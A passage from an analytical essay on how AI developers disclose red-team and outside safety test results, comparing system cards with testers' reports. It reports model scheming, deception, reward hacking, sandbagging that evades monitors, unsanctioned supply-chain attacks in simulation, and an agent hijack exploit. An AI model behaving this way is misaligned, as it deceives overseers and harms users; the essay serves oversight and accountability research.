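*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*/100]

This simplifies to *t* = 100 × √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 0.9, the square root is 0.316 and the cutoff is about 24.

| Developers with results, out of 100 | Cutoff | Silent because they have no result | Silent despite having a result | Average hidden score |
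|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 50 | 21 | 21 |
| 90 | 24 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 99 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

More testing doesn't immediately reduce the number of hidden results. About as many developers hide a result when 90 have results as when 50 do, because many more have something to hide. But silence hurts them more, since outsiders assume a silent developer's score is 24 when 90 have results, compared with 41 when 50 do. Outsiders assume the same score for developers without results, though they have hidden nothing.

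Announcing that a test took place would make it harder for a developer to hide the result. If outsiders know that a developer has a result, the developer can no longer pass for one that has none, and the unraveling argument applies again. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where investors may find out whether a firm has information. The more likely they are to find out, the lower the firm's cutoff for disclosure.

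Before anyone knows the result of a red team test, the company should commit to announcing that the test took place. Otherwise it could announce only the tests that went well. A developer worried about revealing an unreleased product could agree at the outset that the tester will disclose the engagement on launch day. This would give attackers no useful information and do the company little harm. Contract terms that prevent a tester from revealing that she tested a model are therefore harder to justify than terms that keep her transcripts confidential.

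### Where real cases differ from the model

Charnock and colleagues fear that a bare statement that an assessment took place will reassure people too much. In the Grossman and Milgrom model, the same statement would alarm people, because they would ask why the findings were missing. The two views differ on how readers behave, which Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested in laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* Recipients were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld information, and as a result senders did not always disclose it. Laboratory participants may be less careful than a regulator or a large customer, but the result supports Charnock and colleagues' worry. An announcement would probably work better if it stated plainly that the developer had received the findings and chosen not to publish them.

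The model also depends on everyone agreeing on what a good score is. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains that firms may not disclose everything when they are unsure what their audience wants. Suppose an AI model is excellent at finding security holes in software. A company that protects networks may want to buy it, while a regulator may want to restrict it. A developer that expects both to read its report may prefer not to disclose the result.

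Publishing may also harm a developer, for example by revealing a trade secret. Suppose everyone knows that each developer has a result, but publishing it does harm equivalent to losing 10 points. If every developer below 20 stays silent, outsiders assume that the silent ones average 10. A developer that scored exactly 20 would then end up with 10 whether it published or stayed silent, so 20 is the cutoff. Some developers may therefore have good reasons to stay silent, even if everyone knows the tests took place.

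Finally, real test results rarely fit on one scale, so a developer can publish an impressive result on biological risks and leave out a poor one on fraud. The model also assumes that whatever a company discloses is true, but a developer can publish a summary that no reader can verify.

### Whether compulsory publication would discourage testing

In the model, chance decides which developers have results, but real developers choose whether to test, and one objection to compulsory publication is that they might test less. The example with uniform scores shows why. Suppose outsiders think half of developers have results, and a developer is deciding whether to commission a test. If it has no result to publish, outsiders will treat it as a 41. A developer that tests can publish any score above 41 and hide anything lower, so it has a 41% chance of being treated as a 41 and a 59% chance of publishing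 a score that averages 71, for an overall average of 59. Because it can hide bad results, testing improves its reputation by about 17 points on average.

Now suppose that every test is visible and every result must be published. The developer can expect an average of 50 if it tests, and outsiders will also assume 50 if it doesn't. The test no longer improves its reputation on average, so even a small cost, or a dislike of risk, could lead it not to test.

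This is a serious objection to a rule that requires publication but leaves testing voluntary. It is much weaker if the rule also requires testing, since developers could no longer avoid bad results by not testing. Even if testing were voluntary, outsiders might not keep assuming that a developer that refused to test would have scored about average. They would reasonably suspect that companies with weak models were more likely to refuse, so refusing would hurt a developer's reputation. Developers also have reasons to test apart from reputation, because faults are usually easier to fix before millions of people use the product.

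Even if a developer had to publish every result, it could choose easy tests or give testers too little time to find much. A publication rule would therefore also have to cover the quality of the testing.

### Report, repair, publish

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that keeps a flaw secret only for as long as the company needs to repair it. One successful example is CAISI's work in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the system, and later tested the released version.

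CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could use in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says that CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. It reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI published its account on 12 September.

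Users got a safer product quickly, and the public learned how serious the flaws had been after the danger had passed. But OpenAI wrote the account. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published two weeks later, contains no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts, so even small details are hard to check. For example, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers, not CAISI, had first thought the flaws unexploitable. OpenAI's post is the better source, but NIST's statement doesn't settle who thought so.

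A security researcher who has signed nothing can set a deadline and publish if the company misses it. A tester whose contract requires written approval to publish can't make that threat, so publication depends on the company's willingness to finish the approval process. Poor reporting channels can have the opposite effect, leading people to publish flaws without reporting them to the company. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers did not know where to report flaws in AI systems, and they link this to the many jailbreaks posted on social media.

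A flaw in a model may have no complete fix, which is the biggest difference from ordinary software. The vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent were partly conventional software faults, which helps explain why they were fixed quickly. In its work on biological safeguards, by contrast, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports over several months. OpenAI changed its product, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers, the models that flag harmful content, and UK AISI tested again. By the end, attacks on the whole system were still possible, but they required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while they were being developed, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker.

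OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuing effort to protect its browser agent from instructions that attackers plant in web pages. If the repair never ends, a promise to publish once it is finished may never take effect. A fixed publication date would work better, with the attack method removed from the report if it is still dangerous by then.

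Some findings also describe nothing a company could fix. If an evaluator concludes that a model can carry out long programming tasks by itself, the company may see that as the product's main attraction. With no patch to wait for, coordinated disclosure offers no reason to delay publication, though information hazards might. Benchmarks raise another difficulty because, as the MLCommons document notes, they make public claims about how systems compare, whereas a vulnerability report describes a single defect. A developer near the bottom of a ranking could ask for time to improve, but by the time the ranking was published, it would no longer describe the models people had been choosing between.

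Repairs also reach users unevenly. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once, but a company that has released a model's weights can't alter the copies people have already downloaded. If an attack works on several companies' models and only one company has repaired its model, publishing the attack may still endanger the other companies' users.

The weight these dangers deserve depends on whether publishing flaws mainly speeds up repairs or mainly helps attackers. The best-known evidence comes from software. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Arora and others (2010) in which disclosure led to faster patches. This supports the argument that publication pressures developers to fix flaws, but it may not carry over to AI models. A software company can often fix a flaw completely, whereas a model developer under pressure might train its model to refuse the published prompts and leave the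 underlying weakness in place. Patching speed also doesn't measure how many people attackers harmed before the flaw was fixed.

The ChatGPT Agent case can't settle the question either, because OpenAI made the repair before anything became public. A useful study of AI models would compare the dates when companies received reports of flaws, repaired them and published them, retest the repairs with new attacks, and count attempted misuse before and after publication. Companies hold much of this information in bounty records and usage logs, and could release the dates and totals without describing any attacks.

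## Company summaries compared with testers' own reports

Companies hold most of the records, but when a developer summarises an outside test in its system card and the tester also writes about it, outsiders can compare the two accounts. They can note what appears in only one account, what the company added or worded more gently, and when each account was published. They also need to know which version of the model the tester had, who could change the text, and how long the tester had access, since a summary may be short only because the test was short.

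Readers can partly compare company summaries with testers' own reports for four models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The date of a system card matters too, because companies revise their cards after publishing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, opens with a log of changes the company made on three days in September, the month of release.

### GPT-5

METR had access to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, for three weeks before OpenAI released it. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning in some of the tests and gave it background information about the model's training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and METR's report appeared on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had the final say on the card, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report.

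According to the card, METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to significantly mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. METR expected these conclusions to hold after another improvement about as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to this model. The main number behind the conclusions was the model's time horizon. METR estimated that the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 65 minutes to four and a half hours), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3.

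OpenAI doesn't seem to have distorted any of this. METR described its GPT-5 conclusions on automated research and self-replication in much the same way as OpenAI had when it evaluated a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025. OpenAI also printed METR's criticism of the timing. METR said that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed, because these risks also arise from use inside the company and theft of the model. The Future of Life Institute recorded that outsiders finished their safety tests of GPT-5 after OpenAI had deployed it widely among its own staff, which supports METR's point.

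The clearest difference is in how the two companies report cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that having an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of the model cheating. The passage on METR's work in OpenAI's system card gives the reassuring result in detail, saying that a monitor went through 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. It mentions the cheating only in a sentence about what else METR's full report contains, where it calls it "reward hacking" and gives no count or example. Someone who read only the system card would know that METR had found some cheating, but not that it had found a lot.

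OpenAI did disclose other bad behaviour. A few paragraphs later, it reports results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In tests designed to provoke deception, gpt-5-thinking acted deceptively in roughly 4% of trials and o3 in 8%, while a version of GPT-5 trained to answer any request did so in 28%. OpenAI also reported METR's observation that the model sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach. METR was assessing the risk from autonomous models, so OpenAI may have treated cheating as a side matter.

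METR's report also left out some material. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote in a reply on the forum LessWrong that METR had removed details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

OpenAI's answers to the checklist were an important part of the evidence, because METR's tests did not include rigorous measures against deliberate deception by the model. The answers covered questions such as whether training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and METR says they raised its confidence. The card gives the public only summarised examples of them, one of which is that no known evidence directly contradicts METR's core results. The exact wording matters here, because "no known evidence" might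 mean that OpenAI had searched its internal results thoroughly, or that a few people could not think of any. Readers have to rely on the judgement of METR, which saw the original answers.

The missing context about the interim report is harder to assess. METR sent the report six days before the launch, and a reader might reasonably want to know what OpenAI did in response.

METR's report did not make clear enough which GPT-5 model METR had tested, a small point on which OpenAI's card was clearer. Sato agreed that this would be good to specify, and referred the reader to the card.

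### gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its model with downloadable weights, two days before GPT-5. METR's role in that release was to review the methodology of the retraining experiments, which covered biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these experiments. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability in both fields. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

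OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of that paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. It also held a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. A recommendation was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, proposed better or additional measurements, and was feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

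OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that the company acted on 11. METR (2025) later reviewed its own 17 recommendations and published a score for each type.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
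| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI took most of the advice about drawing out more of the model's capabilities and declined most of the requests for more tests, a split that the figure "11 of 22" doesn't show. OpenAI explains why it turned down three items reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For instance, it did only a partial rerun of its experiments with a stronger software setup because it expected little gain from a full one. The card doesn't explain why OpenAI declined the other eight items, although METR says it received reasons for those it had proposed.

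The two sets of totals are also hard to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But OpenAI counts 12 recommendations as highly urgent, and METR gave that label to only six of its own, so the other six would have to come from those five. OpenAI may have grouped or labelled the items differently. The discrepancy is minor, but it is visible only because METR published its own count.

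OpenAI and METR disagree more seriously about one item. METR understood OpenAI to be claiming that it had implemented nine of METR's 17 recommendations, one more than METR counted. The extra one seems to be a request for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High. OpenAI lists this request as implemented, saying that it clarified the criteria. METR considers it only partly addressed because OpenAI has not published any clear criteria. OpenAI instead said that it decides through a holistic process that takes account of test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

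The request was important because OpenAI's main safety claim for gpt-oss is that even the retrained model fell short of High. That claim relied heavily on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can fix a mistake in a laboratory procedure. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. In OpenAI's 108-question version, the median score for scientists with PhDs was 42%, and every model, including gpt-oss, scored lower. Readers can't tell whether a score of 43% would have made gpt-oss High, or what else OpenAI would have wanted to see first.

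The publication review affected the same item. METR's explanation of how OpenAI had responded on the criteria originally mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI, which treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove this. METR complied, described the edit in a footnote and added that its conclusions were unchanged. The footnote is a good example of a redaction statement, a tester's public note on whether removed material mattered, because readers can see what the passage was about and why it was removed. They still can't find out how OpenAI's paper changed on the one subject where the company and its reviewer disagreed.

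METR's summary appeared on 23 October, 11 weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss. OpenAI could not change the copies people had already downloaded, so by then the argument could affect only later models.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's own system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, includes Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early checkpoint of the model, even for use inside the company. Apollo gave this advice because the checkpoint schemed and deceived so readily in its tests.

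Anthropic also attributed the behaviour Apollo saw to the checkpoint being far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic said it had already noticed this fault and had largely removed it through later training. It based its claim that the final model was mostly free of the behaviour on its own less formal tests, so the card gave readers no outside confirmation of the fix.

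Anthropic still deserves some credit for publishing the advice, since it could have justified withholding it by arguing that nobody would ever use the version tested. But an unfavourable result on an early checkpoint, followed by a fix, reflects fairly well on a developer. It would be harder to publish a tester's advice against releasing the final version, given a few days before launch.

A report on the final model from a second outside evaluator would have helped. METR evaluated Claude Opus 4, according to its progress report, but its public list of reports includes none on that model. Anthropic partly addressed the problem for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute records that outside testers sent summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce and compared with its own investigations of the early snapshots and the final version. This is better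 evidence about the released model than an informal check, although the developer still does the checking.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra and an outside tester's lead to opposite conclusions. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 and described what it considered most important about the launch in the model's card and its *Safety overview* (2026). It calls Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within what it has permission to do. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

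On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a victim through software or suppliers it trusts.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's figure is an average over many ordinary coding tasks, and a model can behave better on average while doing worse in one kind of situation. A simulation also can't show how often the model would behave the same way with customers.

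Even so, for 25 days after the launch, a reader who had only OpenAI's overview would have thought Astra respected boundaries better than Sol, the opposite of what UK AISI found. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI had UK AISI's result when it wrote the overview, and the public doesn't know whether OpenAI had any say over UK AISI's text.

OpenAI qualified its claim from the start. In the card's overview, it noted that models may behave differently when they recognise a test and that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. On 9 September the company expanded the card's alignment section to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". UK AISI's result, published 19 days later, illustrates that warning well.

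Another outside report on Astra shows that a company's description can be more alarming than a tester's. OpenAI describes the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" with the right tools and access. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security company Irregular agreed that offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but its tests produced no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular also found almost no change in evasion, where Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The two descriptions are compatible, since a system can be well protected without being fully hardened.

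This is what one would expect, since a company can advertise a model with a finding that it is powerful, but not with a finding that it cheats or exceeds its instructions. In the GPT-5 card, too, OpenAI reported the time horizon with its confidence interval but covered the cheating in half a sentence. Claude Opus 4 is an exception, as Anthropic printed a damaging finding about behaviour in full. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a reader with limited time would do well to check a card's statements about misbehaviour before those about capability.

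### Tests with no second report

Readers could not compare Google's summary of the outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the testers' own reports, because Google did not name the testers. According to the Future of Life Institute, they covered autonomous systems, cybersecurity, societal risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They had access to a preview version with its safety filters disabled, and at least one had it for more than three weeks, longer than any tester of GPT-5 had. Google paid the testers for their time and did not log their prompts or the model's answers. Google's own staff wrote the only public account of the results.

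These were decent conditions for testing, and the findings may have been excellent. But Google, like xAI, didn't name its testers, so readers can't check the company's description with them or find out whether they depend on Google for much of their income. METR evaluated a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same period, and outsiders can't tell whether it was one of the unnamed testers or worked separately. Google could have settled this by listing the testers' names, which would have revealed nothing about the model.

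Google has since named some of its testers. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that UK AISI had been given early access and that Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode had done independent assessments. Readers can now look for the testers' own reports, but whether these exist depends on the testers' contracts and whether they have time to write.

Many named testers also have no public report of their own to compare with the company's summary. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5. OpenAI's examples of published work include only two of them, METR and Irregular (then called Pattern Labs). Others may have published reports, but the public knows about most of the nine mainly through OpenAI's summary. METR's progress report also mentions evaluations of Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Neither has an entry in METR's list of reports, though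 METR publishes some of its measurements on an online dashboard.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI summarised work by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio found that the retrained model generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open model available for comparison. Immediately after this finding, OpenAI described its own later tests, in which two newer open models had caught up. Those tests are relevant because OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would give people something they could not already download. But they replace SecureBio's finding that gpt-oss was ahead with OpenAI's finding that it was not, and without SecureBio's own account, readers can't tell whether SecureBio would have accepted the comparison.

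We can't easily tell which way these gaps bias the evidence. Companies that let testers publish probably have less to fear from it, which would make company summaries look more accurate in the available pairs than they usually are. Testers may also be keener to write up a striking result than a dull one, which would make disagreements look more common than they are. OpenAI accounts for three of the four models here, mostly because more outsiders have published about its models, so the comparisons can't show that it summarises outside work worse than Google or xAI.

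Agreement between two texts is weaker evidence than it looks when the company has reviewed both. OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5, gpt-oss and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as well as METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had removed an important finding from one of these reports, the finding would be missing from both the card and the report, and comparing them would show no disagreement. METR's statements about its redactions are the main protection against this, but they depend on METR being free to make them. A disagreement that remains after the review, such as the one over the criteria for High, is much more informative because the company could have prevented it.

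## How much system cards disclose

Only a few models have two accounts of the same test to compare. For the rest, several research groups have scored or counted what many developers publish. The scores are mostly low, and other writers cite them as evidence that companies report less about safety than they used to. The studies provide fairly convincing evidence that disclosure is low, but much weaker evidence that it has declined.

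### Whether reporting has got worse

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that independent auditors should check AI companies' safety claims, and they review in an appendix how far current outside testing falls short of that. They find that reporting is inconsistent between companies and within the same company. Results most often reach the public through system cards, which frequently mention outside testers only in general terms and give little detail about methods. Some cards name the testers, and sometimes the tester or the company publishes more elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues accept that information hazards justify some omissions, but think such reasons fall far short of explaining all of them.

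The review does not use a sample of system cards or a scoring rubric. Brundage and colleagues cited published work where they could and otherwise relied on their own experience. Several of them work at METR or Apollo Research, so they know firsthand how external testing is done, but they also have an interest in seeing more of it.

The appendix adds that "by some analyses" the quality of reporting has declined over time, and cites two studies. Neither study measures changes in how companies report outside tests.

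*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A report got 0 for a subject it did not cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap arises because the researchers found independent papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, but counted a developer's report even if it ignored the subject.

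Reuel and colleagues found that reporting declined mainly on environmental costs and bias. Environmental reporting scores averaged 2.25 for the four models in the sample released in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. The subject closest to ordinary red teaming is sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence. Its third-quarter scores fell from 1.5 in 2022 to 1.0 in 2023 and 0.59 in 2024, then rose to 1.36 in 2025. The researchers also looked at reports of joint testing with UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they dealt with matters outside the study, such as biosecurity. The study therefore can't show whether companies now report that kind of testing better or worse.

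The researchers' ten interviews with people at AI developers may be more informative about red teaming than the scores are. One interviewee said companies don't report their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. If these motives influence what companies report about carbon emissions, they probably also influence what companies report about failed safeguards.

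*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less, because 55 of the indicators were new, 36 had been altered, and only nine stayed the same. On the index's web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), the team explains that it made several indicators stricter so that companies would get credit only for useful information.

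Participation in the index also fell. In 2024, 14 companies filled in reports, each publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 only seven did so, and the researchers pieced together the practices of six more from public sources. Mistral, which took part in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points. Its score might have fallen a lot even if it had removed nothing from its website.

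Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, though this information is unrelated to safety tests.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before, the same pattern as in Wan and colleagues' scores. Both statements probably rest largely on the same index rather than on two independent measurements.

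### Risk results and outside testers

Wan and colleagues' scores for a single year are more useful than the trend. Five of the 100 indicators concern risks, and two of these are about outsiders. One measures whether the company discloses which outside organisations evaluated the model before release, and the other whether it discloses whom it contracted to evaluate risks.

Every indicator counts equally, so Anthropic's 60% for risks means that it earned three points out of five. The paper names the companies that earned some of the points and gives each company's percentage. Together these determine who earned the rest:

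| Company and model | Lists the risks considered | Risk results out with the model | Names outsiders who tested before release | Names contracted evaluators | Others can repeat the tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 60% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 60% |
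| OpenAI, o3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 60% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 40% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1; Google, Gemini 2.5; Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | No | No | No | No | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3; Midjourney V7; Mistral Medium 3; xAI, Grok 3 | No | No | No | No | No | 0% |

Only four of the 13 companies got credit for publishing risk results with their models, while 12 published capability results. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a product, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. This fits the earlier comparisons, in which OpenAI described its models' capabilities more fully than their cheating.

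Anthropic earned no point in the column on testing before release, which is odd because its system card for Claude Opus 4 printed Apollo Research's damaging advice. The indicator's full specification is presumably stricter than its one-line definition, or the scorers may have counted Apollo under contracted evaluators. Either way, a company that publishes an unwelcome finding in full can score the same on this item as one that publishes nothing.

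The table covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, and its four best-known developers have all replaced theirs since. Google would probably do better now that it has named outside testers for Gemini 3.

Developers disclose less about agents, which are products that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Its questions on safety and evaluation include one about third-party testing. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information, and only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

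Staufer and colleagues counted only information specific to each agent, not documents about the model it runs on. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so some agents with blank entries use a model that has a long system card. The number would look better if the researchers had counted everything a customer could read. Their choice was still reasonable, because an agent has weaknesses that its model alone does not. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were partly ordinary software faults, which a test of the model by itself could easily have missed.

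### Late and missing cards

A system card published after a model's release is little help to people deciding whether to use the model in its first weeks. Wan and colleagues therefore give credit for risk results only if they appear with the release. Three releases in 2025 would have failed or come close to failing on timing alone.

Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April, 22 days later. It said the card was delayed because the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August, six weeks later.

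Google and OpenAI each decided for itself what counted as experimental or frontier, and so whether it owed the public a document. OpenAI's explanation has some merit, since a model weaker than one the company has already tested may add little danger. But readers can accept that argument only if the company publishes enough to show that the new model is weaker. Google's explanation is harder to defend, because a person misusing an experimental model gets the same answers as anyone else.

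Both companies have since published more about their flagship models, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These examples don't show how much either company would publish about a release it considered minor.

### Commitments in safety frameworks

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. Before a company knows whether outside findings are flattering, it can promise in its framework to publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by SaferAI in December 2025, scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

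Unlike the transparency index, SaferAI gives some criteria more weight than others. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which includes transparency. A company that matched the best score any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion would get 47%, 39%, 54% and 75% for the four groups. SaferAI gives such a company 54% overall, which is the average of the four group scores, so the groups appear to count equally.

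Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. If this criterion made up a tenth of the governance group, it would add 7.5 points to Anthropic's governance score and, after averaging over four groups, just under 2 points to its total. If a criterion on publishing test results had the same weight, a company that went from promising nothing to promising full publication would gain 2.5 points overall, which a reader comparing totals would hardly notice.

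The scores are low partly because SaferAI borrowed its demanding criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop theirs. The wording of the commitments is a more serious problem. Many companies say that they "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate", so outsiders can't tell later whether they kept their word. SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened commitments when they revised their frameworks, without giving clear reasons. This is better evidence of decline than the fall in the transparency index, because it comes from comparing a company's earlier text with its later one. But it only covers what companies promised, and a company may publish more than it promised, as Anthropic did with Apollo's advice, or less.

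### Two reporting templates

One response to patchy reporting is a standard list of what a report should contain. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list based on 730 separate recommendations from a review of 52 papers, and on interviews with people who run evaluations or use the results. The list follows a test through five stages. The invented fraud test shows what each stage would add for a reader.

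| Stage | What the template covers | What a reader would learn about the fraud test |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The purpose of the test and whether it measures what it claims to | Why the tester thought that long conversations resemble real fraud |
| Before execution | The plan, the scoring rules and the risk that the model has seen the questions | What counted as helping |
| Execution | Records of each run, settings and changes made along the way | Which version the tester used, and how |
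| Lifecycle | Access to the data and later upkeep | Who may read the 40 conversations |
| Reporting and publication | Openness about the process, and whether others can repeat the test | Whether an agreement limited what the tester could publish, and whether other tests went unreported |

The last row would be the most valuable for judging a system card, but it is also the hardest to fill in. Evaluation Cards presents a public tool that completes cards automatically from existing sources, and it leaves out many items that people rarely publish. It argues that earlier templates failed partly because they asked evaluators to fill in long new forms. That is probably right, but a tool that relies on published information will miss any unpublished tests.

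The tool was applied to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so the shortage of second accounts described earlier extends far beyond red teaming. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings can produce different scores, so the differences needn't mean that any organisation misrepresented its results. But they do give readers reason to be wary of relying on a single published score.

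STREAM, a 2025 standard, is narrower and more detailed. It covers evaluations of chemical and biological dangers in the reports that developers publish with their models. Under STREAM, a report should explain how a test relates to a realistic threat, how the test was built and scored, and what the testers did to draw out the model's full ability. The report should also give the model's results, a baseline such as human experts' scores, and the reasoning from the results to a conclusion about danger.

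OpenAI's system card for gpt-oss reported results and baselines well but left out the criteria for High capability that METR had asked for, which shows why the reasoning matters. A card that followed STREAM closely would have had to supply those criteria or make their absence obvious.

### Tests that nobody mentions

All these studies measure what companies have written or what researchers managed to find, and the two can differ widely. Wan and colleagues had an AI system repeat their search for the six companies that didn't submit reports, and on average it found additional information for 13 of the 100 indicators. Without the AI system, the researchers would have missed this information and might have recorded some of it as undisclosed. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "none found" from "none", and use "none" only when they have confirmed that something doesn't exist. Companies could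 have settled many of the doubtful cases, but the researchers got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Companies can also raise their scores by responding to assessors. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. AI21 Labs' score rose by 19. Some of the information was new to the public, which is a good result. But a company with staff available for these exchanges will look more open than an equally open company without such staff.

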